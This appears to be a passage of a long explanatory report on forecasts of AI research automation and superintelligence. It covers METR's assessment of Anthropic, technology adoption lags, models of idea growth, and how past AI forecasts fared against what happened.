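|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The productivity gains that staff report keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Each extra point on a benchmark index keeps adding more to productivity | July or December 2027 |
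| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming a software-only singularity | Sometime in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods agree closely, but they share much of their evidence. Several use Anthropic's data, and a mistake in METR's estimate would affect more than one of them, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent forecasts would be.

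The February date is the least convincing. To get it, the group kept only the runs of its model that reached a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, which was very unlikely under the model. Those runs may describe the real world well, but the model's structure may also be wrong, and selecting its fastest runs wouldn't fix that. When the group also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date moved later.

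Lifland and colleagues acknowledge some of these weaknesses. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warn that the modeling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusions. They also say that staff may overestimate their own productivity gains, and they could not firmly establish why their earlier model was wrong.

Their 2027 forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anthropic has already postponed one training run. If longer delays followed and no Superhuman AI Researcher appeared in 2027, nobody could tell whether the group had overestimated the pace of research or whether the slowdown had pushed the date back.

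Mowshowitz is a little less confident about 2027. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. The planned system would "further progress on deep learning and alignment", which need not mean replacing every human researcher.

### What researchers expected a year earlier

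AI researchers were divided about this loop well before METR's assessment. Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics.

Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI would first make researchers faster, then handle parts of projects under human direction, and finally run whole research cycles alone. At that last stage, one professor said, "the human will become the bottleneck", and companies would try to remove people from the process. Anthropic has not reached that stage, according to METR's findings. Employees said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

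The interviewees disagreed much more about what would happen after AI could do research on its own. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were.

Field and colleagues recruited people who had published on related subjects and asked them to recommend others. Only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, and 20 of those 25 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The sample was not meant to represent the whole field, so this 80% is not a reliable estimate for AI researchers in general.

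The interviewees also discussed whether companies would release AI that can do research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep it internal and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason for keeping it internal, which came up in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Ten interviewees pointed out that a company needs revenue, which favors releasing its best models. Some expected companies to sell weaker versions and keep the best ones for themselves.

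If companies keep such models internal, the laboratory date and the adoption date will move further apart. Outsiders might not know that a Superhuman AI Researcher existed until months after it had started work. Adoption figures would give little warning, because the most important users would be inside the company that built the system.

METR's pilot study of forecasts, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, concerns the most extreme version of the loop, in which AI agents compress many years of progress into months. Some economic models predict that this could happen. To make ten years of progress in six months, a company would have to work 20 times as fast. The bottleneck formula implies that AI would have to speed up at least 95% of the work, even if it did its part instantly.

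According to the pilot study, if trends held, AI agents might take less than a decade to match human researchers on difficult projects that last months. The AI Futures Project now expects AI to surpass the best researchers in about a year. Even if that forecast is right, research might not speed up anywhere near 20-fold, at least at first, because experiments and training runs would still take time.

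### How far to trust the speed-up

Anthropic employees report far larger gains than METR found for the company as a whole. In informal Slack polls in October, staff who used its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because gains for individuals do not add up to the same gain for the company.

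Under the bottleneck formula, the two figures could still both be right. If AI makes 45% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole runs 1.7 times faster. It also runs 1.7 times faster if AI makes 55% of the work four times faster. We therefore cannot use the overall pace to confirm what employees say about their own productivity.

More careful measurements show smaller gains. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people estimated a median threefold increase in speed from AI tools, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. The difference could be explained by people using some of the extra speed for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Similarly, Anthropic's developers now produce eight times as much code as they did before coding agents, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

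Experiments don't rely on self-reports, but they have become difficult to run. In METR's trials, AI sped up software developers by a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2. In February, METR (2026) warned that this was probably too low, because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. The developers who benefited most from AI may have been the hardest to recruit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably measure how long people worked when they ran several AI agents at once.

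If staff always exaggerate the gain from AI threefold, the doubling time in the AI Futures Project's August method stays the same and the Automated Coder arrives only eight months later. The error becomes serious if staff exaggerate more as the models become more impressive, because the gain then appears to grow faster than it does.

Scarce computing power is a more basic obstacle. One interviewee thought that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries, which would give a company good reason to move chips from serving customers to research. But more AI agents produce more ideas to test, and each test needs chips.

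METR saw no evidence that computing power, data or a lack of better algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, so it has little confidence in this conclusion. The forecast also ends in autumn 2027, and a shortage could begin after that, when a loop of AI speeding up AI research, if it had started on schedule, would need far more computing power to continue.

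Slow experiments limit even a company with plenty of chips. Researchers who find a better training method still have to train a model with it before they benefit fully. Lifland and colleagues added this delay to their forecasting model in August, which reduced the chance of a very fast transition to superintelligence. They had no comparable reason to forecast a much later date for the Automated Coder, since people can reach that milestone through the ordinary cycle of training and testing.

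There is also evidence that AI does worse in everyday research than benchmarks imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts predict. The length of task at which OpenAI's models succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than in *AI 2027*. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable figures.

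Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt forecasts that convert benchmark scores directly into months or years of autonomous work. It does not rule out METR's result, because an assistant that can finish only short tasks may still double the pace if researchers give it enough of them. But it makes the next step, replacing the researchers, less certain. AI would then have to decide which tasks are worth doing and notice when a long project is going wrong, and those abilities are much harder to test than programming.

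Better tests may not settle the matter soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they improve. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis. Outsiders will be able to check whether the models Anthropic releases in 2027 continue the faster trend, although its researchers may be using much better models by then.

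## Whether faster exchange of information brings the date forward

Faster exchange of information leads people to adopt technologies sooner, though by less than one might expect. News of an invention once travelled by ship and now reaches anyone with a phone within minutes, and countries start using new technologies sooner after their invention than they did a century ago. Faster exchange has a smaller effect on the date when a laboratory first builds superintelligence, and forecasts that extrapolate recent AI progress already include much of that effect. These trends therefore don't show that forecasts based on the past, including forecasts of superintelligence, must be too late, although some people conclude that they do.

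### Accelerating returns

In the best-known version of the argument, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so a century of progress at the 2001 rate would take only 25 years. A fixed doubling time would make it 30 years, but Kurzweil also expected the doubling time to shrink.

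He illustrated the feedback with a small model. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. If *V* is proportional to *W*, and people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to *V*, then

d*W*/d*t* = *cW*,

where *c* is a constant. Knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. If people also spend exponentially more on computers, *c* is no longer constant, and the growth rate itself rises.

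Exchange of information matters most in Kurzweil's writing about machines. A computer can pass on what it has learned at once, whereas a person who has learned French cannot copy the skill into someone else's head. Kurzweil and his colleagues spent years training one computer to recognize speech, and afterwards anyone could download the result in seconds. This argument is stronger than the usual one about email and the web because it concerns skills that people can acquire only through long practice.

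Kurzweil's evidence came mostly from computing. He found that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. That acceleration did not last. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, or doubled roughly every 20 months. This growth is exponential but steady, even though researchers gained email, the web and online journals during those decades. Kurzweil's broader claim about all technology is harder to test because there is no agreed unit of progress.

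### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, started from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. A larger population contains more people who are clever or lucky enough to invent something, and everyone else can then use it. In the simplest version of his model, technology grows at the rate

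*g* × *p*,

where *p* is the population and *g* is the research productivity of one person.

For most of history, better technology allowed more people to survive but did not make them much richer. If so, the population should have grown faster as it got larger. Kremer tested this with population estimates going back a million years, and found that annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

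He also used a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. By 1500, their ranking in technology matched their ranking in land area, and so presumably in initial population. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then Australia. Tasmania came fourth, as its people had no boomerangs and had lost the ability to make bone tools. Flinders Island came last because its people had died out. If population had no effect on technology, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120.

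The experiment shows that contact is valuable, but it provides little evidence about whether faster contact is better. Kremer treated most of the world as a single pool of inventors because fire, iron tools and tame dogs had thousands of years to spread. In his model, an idea that takes centuries to arrive still counts. Joining two isolated populations therefore helps a great deal, but the model gives no reason to expect a similar gain when people already in contact exchange ideas faster. Kremer did mention that closer intellectual contact might make each researcher more productive, and that researchers in a larger population might duplicate more of one another's work.

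Kremer's paper includes a warning about extrapolating this kind of growth. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two other engineers fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Kremer presumed they were joking. The date passed last month with about 8 billion people alive. Population growth had begun to slow by the 1970s, largely because people with higher incomes have fewer children, so better technology no longer made the number of inventors grow faster and faster.

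### Years to 50 or 100 million users

To argue that adoption is getting faster, popular lists compare how long a few technologies took to reach a given number of users. Top Indian News' *Tech's Turbocharged Trajectory* (2024) reports that the telephone took 75 years to reach 100 million users and the mobile phone took 16. A chart by the data company Statista uses 50 million users and lists 50 years for the telephone and 12 for the mobile phone. Recent lists usually end with ChatGPT, at two months.

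According to an older list, radio took 38 years to reach 50 million users, television 13 and the Internet 4. *The Internet as Hyperbole* traces these figures to a 1997 report by the bank Morgan Stanley. The US Department of Commerce repeated them the following year, and soon they appeared in a report for the European Commission, in newspapers and in academic books. Some writers applied the US figures unchanged to Asia or the whole world.

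The 38 years for radio come from a Morgan Stanley graph, which shows radio starting in 1922 and reaching about 50 million Americans in 1960, although other data show it passing that mark by 1930. For the Internet, the Commerce Department counted from 1993, when a browser first made it easy for the public to use. Counted from 1969, when its predecessor ARPANET began operating, the Internet took about 28 years. *The Internet as Hyperbole* instead uses American data throughout and starts each count when the technology settled into its lasting form, such as the first commercial broadcast for radio and the first commercial access providers for the Internet.

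| Technology | Count starts | Users after 5 years | Users after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1878 | 0.6 million | 0.9 million |
| Radio | 1920 | 17 million | 56 million |
| Television | 1945 | 16 million | 80 million |
| Internet | 1989 | 6 million | 79 million |

If everyone in a household with the technology is counted as a user, radio, television and the Internet each reached 50 million Americans in under ten years, while the telephone took about 43. As a share of the population, the Internet spread more slowly than radio or television, since there were far more Americans by then. Counting whole households makes the figures rough and probably overstates how fast the Internet spread, because many people in connected homes did not use it.

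A fixed number of users also becomes easier to reach as the world's population grows. One hundred million people were about 4% of humanity in 1950 and little more than 1% in 2023.

The figure for ChatGPT is an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS, who cited web traffic data from the firm Similarweb (Taipei Times, 2023). It counts people who used the site at least once in a month, and Fortune (2023) described them as having "experimented" with it. Telephone users had to pay for a line and have a company run a wire to their home, whereas ChatGPT users opened a free web page on a device they already owned, over a network that other companies had spent decades building. Lists also count the telephone from Alexander Graham Bell's patent, but ChatGPT from the day it opened to the public. Counted from OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018, ChatGPT took more than four years.

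Other free apps make a fairer comparison. According to Taipei Times, TikTok passed the same mark roughly nine months after launching worldwide, and Instagram took 30 months. ChatGPT was still much faster, so the lists are right that it spread exceptionally quickly. But ChatGPT was a free online product that ran on existing infrastructure, so its speed does not show that a technology which needs new factories, wires or licenses would now spread in months.

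### Adoption lags across countries

Economists have better evidence, because they can compare many technologies in many countries with one method. They estimate the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. Records seldom show the first use, so economists infer it from later figures, such as the number of telephone lines. These figures follow a curve of roughly the same shape in every country. The curve starts later in countries with a longer lag and runs lower where people use the technology less intensively.

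*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found an average adoption lag of 45 years, with newer technologies adopted faster than old ones. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that differences between countries closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

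*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo of the World Intellectual Property Organization, recently extended the data to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy. The table gives some of the results. The last column compares how intensively developing and advanced economies use each technology, after adjusting for differences in income.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag | Intensity in developing economies |
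|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years | 81% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years | 76% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

Across all the technologies, the adoption lag falls by about 1.1% for each year later that the technology was invented. In advanced economies it falls by only 0.7% a year, so it halves about once a century. A forecaster who applies the lag of a technology invented in 1950 to one invented in 2025 could therefore shorten it by about 40% for an advanced economy, which is a far smaller correction than the popular lists suggest.

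Even this estimate may be too large. The data end in 2023, so no country can have a 4G lag of more than 14 years, while lags for the spinning machines of 1779 could be as long as two centuries. The starting dates also vary. Fink and colleagues count 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, but solar power from a laboratory cell and electric cars from a prototype. Some of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from counting recent inventions from a later stage of their development.

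Faster exchange of information is also only one possible cause of the shorter adoption lags. Trade, cheaper transport and multinational companies could all have shortened them too. Information can speed up adoption only where a lack of it is causing the delay. Solar power took longer than the telephone to spread, mostly because of its price, even though engineers everywhere could read about solar cells within months.

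A country that adopts a technology sooner does not necessarily use it more. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covers 25 technologies in 139 countries. Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries' lags in adopting them had moved closer to those of rich countries, while the gap in intensity of use had widened. On average, non-Western countries used the technologies 47% as intensively as Western ones. They calculate that changes in lags and intensity together account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and non-Western countries since 1820.

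Mobile networks seem to be an exception, since developing economies are ahead in 4G. But Fink and colleagues measured how many people live within reach of a signal, which includes people who don't own a phone. For personal computers and the Internet, the gap remains large. AI could follow the same pattern. A developer can offer a chatbot in a hundred countries on the same day, which cuts the adoption lag almost to zero, but an adoption date defined by a share of working hours depends on how intensively people use AI.

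### Doubling the rate of imitation

The Bass model shows how much faster communication could speed up adoption within one market. With its average rates of 0.03 for independent adoption (*p*) and 0.38 for imitation (*q*), adoption is fastest after 6.2 years. If people hear about their friends' experiences twice as quickly and *q* doubles to 0.76, the time becomes

ln(0.76 / 0.03) / (0.03 + 0.76) = 4.1 years.

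Doubling the rate of imitation therefore cuts the wait by only a third, because the first adopters, whom others imitate, still arrive at the old rate, *p*. The table shows that *p* must also double to halve the wait.

| Independent adoption (*p*) | Imitation (*q*) | Years until adoption is fastest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.38 | 6.2 |
| 0.03 | 0.76 | 4.1 |
| 0.06 | 0.38 | 4.2 |
| 0.06 | 0.76 | 3.1 |

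Doubling *p* alone speeds adoption almost as much as doubling *q*. A company that wants a new model to spread quickly could therefore gain about as much from showing it to every existing customer as from getting people to talk about it.

Faster communication among customers does not shorten the time a technology spends in the laboratory. If researchers need 15 years to produce something they can sell, doubling *q* brings the moment of fastest adoption forward from 21.2 years to 19.1, a reduction of only 10%. The percentage is smaller when the laboratory stage is longer.

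Faster adoption could still bring a laboratory date forward if developers need feedback from customers. In the earlier example, each of five generations of AI had to reach its fastest adoption before work on the next began, and doubling *q* cuts the total from 31 years to about 20. If one year of use per generation is enough, the total is five years at either rate. In a market of a billion people, doubling *q* would give developers 44 million users after the first year instead of 36 million, and the extra 8 million would probably not reveal many new faults.

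### Faster copying between laboratories

Customers and researchers both exchange information, but exchange among researchers is more directly relevant to the laboratory date. AI researchers often post preprints, which are papers that no journal has reviewed yet, and many publish their code. Some companies release models that anyone can download and modify. A researcher can read about a method in the morning and test it that afternoon, without rebuilding it from a vague description.

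The gain from faster exchange of information depends on how much delay remains. Suppose a project needs ten ideas in sequence, each from a different laboratory. Each idea takes a year to find and then six months to reach the next laboratory through a journal, so the project takes 14.5 years. If preprints cut each six-month delay to one month, the project takes just under 11 years. Instant communication would then save only another nine months, because finding the ideas would still take ten years. AI researchers made most of this saving when they adopted preprints and shared code, so they have little to gain from still faster publication.

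Sharing also adds fewer ideas than a simple sum would suggest, because laboratories make many of the same discoveries. If 100 useful ideas are within reach and each of five laboratories has a 30% chance of finding any one of them this year, a secretive laboratory ends the year with about 30. If all five share everything, they have

100 × (1 − 0.7^5) ≈ 83

between them. Each laboratory has nearly three times as many ideas as it would have alone, not five times.

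Faster copying helps laboratories that are behind more than it helps the leader. A follower can reproduce last year's best model cheaply, but this does not change the date of the first superintelligence unless the follower discovers something the leader can use. Faster copying could also make the leader less willing to spend billions on research that rivals will soon copy.

Leading companies have become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training method. Leading companies also publish less at large conferences than they used to, and Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence in METR's assessment of its research because that evidence could help competitors. So although information in general travels faster each year, the information that matters most for building superintelligence may now travel more slowly than it did in 2018. Researchers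 who change jobs still carry ideas with them, and a company can learn a lot from seeing that a rival's approach works. But forecasters cannot assume that exchange between laboratories will keep getting faster.

### Harder ideas and more researchers

Faster exchange also has to compete with a tendency for discoveries to become more difficult. Kremer discusses a more general model by the economist Charles Jones, in which technology *A* improves each year by

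*g* × *p* × *A*^φ.

If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. Kurzweil's model of computing makes the same assumption. If φ is less than 1, the growth rate falls unless the number of researchers keeps rising. Kremer argues that φ cannot be greater than 1, because economic growth would then have accelerated far more in the twentieth century than it did. With some rough assumptions, his figures imply a φ of about 0.4.

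Jones, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues later measured the problem in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They calculated research productivity in various fields by dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers who produced it. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

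These declines took place while communication improved enormously. Researchers might have done even worse without email and online journals, but faster exchange was not enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems. At the American rate, doubling every researcher's productivity would make up for only 13 years of decline.

The best reply is that AI adds researchers as well as speeding up communication. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, write that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times faster. These are growth rates, so AI can contribute very little for a long time and then suddenly do most of the research. If AI does 1% as much research as people do and that amount grows tenfold a year, total effort rises by only 9% in the first year, but reaches twice the human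 level after two years and 11 times that level after three. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth of this kind to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, though with smaller gains in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow.

In Kremer's terms, AI could restore the link between better technology and more inventors, which broke when richer people began to have fewer children. A company can add AI inventors by buying chips instead of waiting for a generation to grow up. They would also share what they learn in the way Kurzweil described. However, thousands of copies of one model are likely to have the same ideas, so duplicated effort could be a worse problem than it is among people.

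Faster communication between researchers brings the arrival of superintelligence forward by less when AI is adding researchers quickly. Suppose that better communication permanently doubles the productivity of all AI researchers. If research effort is already growing fourfold a year, as computing power does, it would have doubled in six months anyway, so the improvement brings any later milestone forward by at most six months. If effort grew by only 5% a year, the same improvement could bring a milestone forward by up to 14 years. Faster exchange could therefore have saved much more time when people did all the research and their numbers grew slowly.

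### Counting the same speed-up twice

Whether faster exchange of information justifies an earlier forecast depends on how the forecaster made it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and part of that growth comes from better algorithms. They attribute most of the algorithmic gains to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. Researchers made those improvements while reading one another's preprints and reusing one another's code, so the measured growth rate already includes the benefit of sharing work this way.

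If superintelligence needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, it will arrive in four years. A forecaster who takes off a further 20% because information now travels faster will say 3.2 years, which implies that effective compute will grow almost 18-fold a year. She would need evidence that growth is about to speed up that much. Researchers' use of preprints is not such evidence, because they were already using them when growth was tenfold.

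Kurzweil would answer that most experts do not extrapolate this way. He thought that even sophisticated people imagine the future at the current pace of change, which he called the "intuitive linear" view. When a Nobel laureate told him that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that they required a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but he expected progress to speed up enough that they would take only 25 calendar years.

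The same conversion can be applied to the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents put HLMI 18 years away in December 2024. If they meant 18 years of progress at a constant pace, and the pace doubles every decade, the wait is

10 × log₂(1 + 18 × ln 2 / 10) ≈ 11.7 years,

which moves the date from 2042 to 2036. If they had already allowed for acceleration, the correction is a mistake. There is some reason to think that many had. Even in the 2016 round, most respondents thought that the field was speeding up, so they were at least aware of it. AI Impacts could find out by asking respondents how fast they expect progress to be in ten years compared with today.

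Shortening a forecast because research is accelerating is easier to justify when the forecast assumes constant progress. AI Impacts made this assumption when it projected 19 years from researchers' reports of how far their own areas had come. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is evidence of acceleration, although METR attributes most of the change to AI doing research, not to faster exchange between people. The AI Futures Project has already included that finding in its 2027 forecast, so shortening that forecast for the same reason would count the finding twice.

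A forecaster who assumes that AI's benefits will take as many decades to arrive as electricity's did in factories has probably allowed too little for faster communication. The trend in adoption lags gives a rough idea of how much to shorten the estimate. Scott Alexander's ten-year estimate for the diffusion gap needs no such correction, because he had already shortened the personal computer's twenty years, partly to allow for AI's faster spread.

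## How accurate the forecasts have been

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the only forecasts of its arrival that can be scored are those whose dates have passed, and all of them were wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that grades prominent public predictions, lists Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A forecast of 2060 cannot be scored yet, so this scoring counts only against people who expect superintelligence soon. A fairer test is how the same groups did on other AI questions that have resolved.

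On those questions, most groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, especially in mathematics. Company leaders and the AI Futures Project expected somewhat faster progress than occurred. Few forecasts of how much people would use AI can be checked yet, and those that can are harder to interpret.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey that ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and drew 421 respondents. Epoch AI scored the answers a year later. Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of those ranges should have contained the result.

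| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
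| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the share of ranges that held may be out of date.)

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The combined FrontierMath forecast looks better than it should, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was well below the eventual result before the announcement and somewhat above it afterwards.

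Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings.

AI Digest recruited its forecasters mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. They were not typical researchers, so their success does not show that the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts would have done as well.

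The AI Futures Project expected even faster progress in *AI 2027*. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best model scored 74.5%. The estimate depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging over categories gave 58–66%, while the median of the individual predictions was 84%. For task length, progress was 66% of the pace on the graph they first published, but that graph contained an error, and progress was 104% of the pace their model had implied.

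### Todd's comparison

Todd looked at a later period, the 18 months to October 2026. He compared what had happened with an article he wrote in March 2025 and with the forecasts that he and others gave LEAP that summer. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

The panel greatly underestimated how quickly scores on FrontierMath would rise. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median LEAP expert expected 75% by 2030 and the median member of the public expected 50%. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but the best model had already reached 53% by the end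 of 2025. The AI Digest respondents had correctly forecast 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025 months before LEAP began, so later information did not guarantee a better forecast.

An older tournament supports part of Todd's ranking. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts gave probabilities for many events, and 38 of the 172 questions have resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier tournament, held with cash prizes on the forecasting site Metaculus, also underestimated benchmark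 progress.

Todd's comparison is informal. He chose the questions and graded himself, and he never intended the numbers in his March article as formal forecasts. Several of his misses also share a cause, so they are closer to one wrong judgment than to several. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would keep improving at the faster rate seen since 2024, and Todd often picked a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so he underestimated progress on several benchmarks.

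The choice of period also affects which forecasters look accurate, since anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress will do well over 18 months of it. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated the speed of AI progress but were too optimistic about clean energy, so a general reluctance to expect change doesn't explain their errors.

Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders predicted for six months ahead took six to 18 months, up to three times as long as they said. If the same is true of Demis Hassabis's forecast of AGI within two to three years, AGI could arrive as late as 2035. AI Forecast Ledger's record is less favorable, with four misses among the five predictions it has settled, though five hand-picked predictions are far too few to establish a success rate. The misses include OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and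 Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code. Claude now writes that much of Anthropic's code, so Amodei's prediction came true late, at least inside his own company.

### The AI Impacts milestones

AI Impacts has also asked researchers when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones. In June 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 and 2022 answers with what had happened by then. The table gives the year by which respondents thought each milestone had an even chance of being reached.

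| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no single right answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
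| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

Of the milestones forecast in 2016, six came later than respondents expected and six came sooner, which is about what a good median forecast should produce. The 2022 forecasts were much worse. Nine milestones came sooner than expected and none came later, and respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Three of the nine, including poker, had already happened when AI Impacts sent out the survey. ChatGPT then reached five more within about three months, though respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

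Alexander suspects that the 2016 group was partly lucky. The median forecast date moved only three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. Respondents seem to have picked a number of years that sounded reasonable for an easy, medium or hard task, and in 2016 those numbers happened to match what followed over the next few years.

Researchers in the 2022 group were also bad at predicting the order in which AI would reach the milestones. The correlation between their predicted order and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. This is a serious problem for forecasts of HLMI, because its date depends on the last task that machines learn to do. Researchers who thought that proving theorems was decades harder than folding laundry may be just as wrong now about which tasks machines will learn last.

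Most of the 2023 survey's milestones are still open. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to download and fine-tune a large language model without help. RE-Bench includes a similar task with GPT-2, an early and much smaller model, and by the end of 2025 the best AI scored above the human baseline on the benchmark as a whole. That milestone seems to have come early as well, though fine-tuning such a small model is an easier test.

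### A Millennium Prize Problem

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions in mathematics that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025, when LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of them by 2040. Murphy and colleagues report a median of 60%, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

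About a year later, in November 2026, AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. thezvi mentions only in passing, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the proof came via Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Todd thinks AI had probably solved another in September, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

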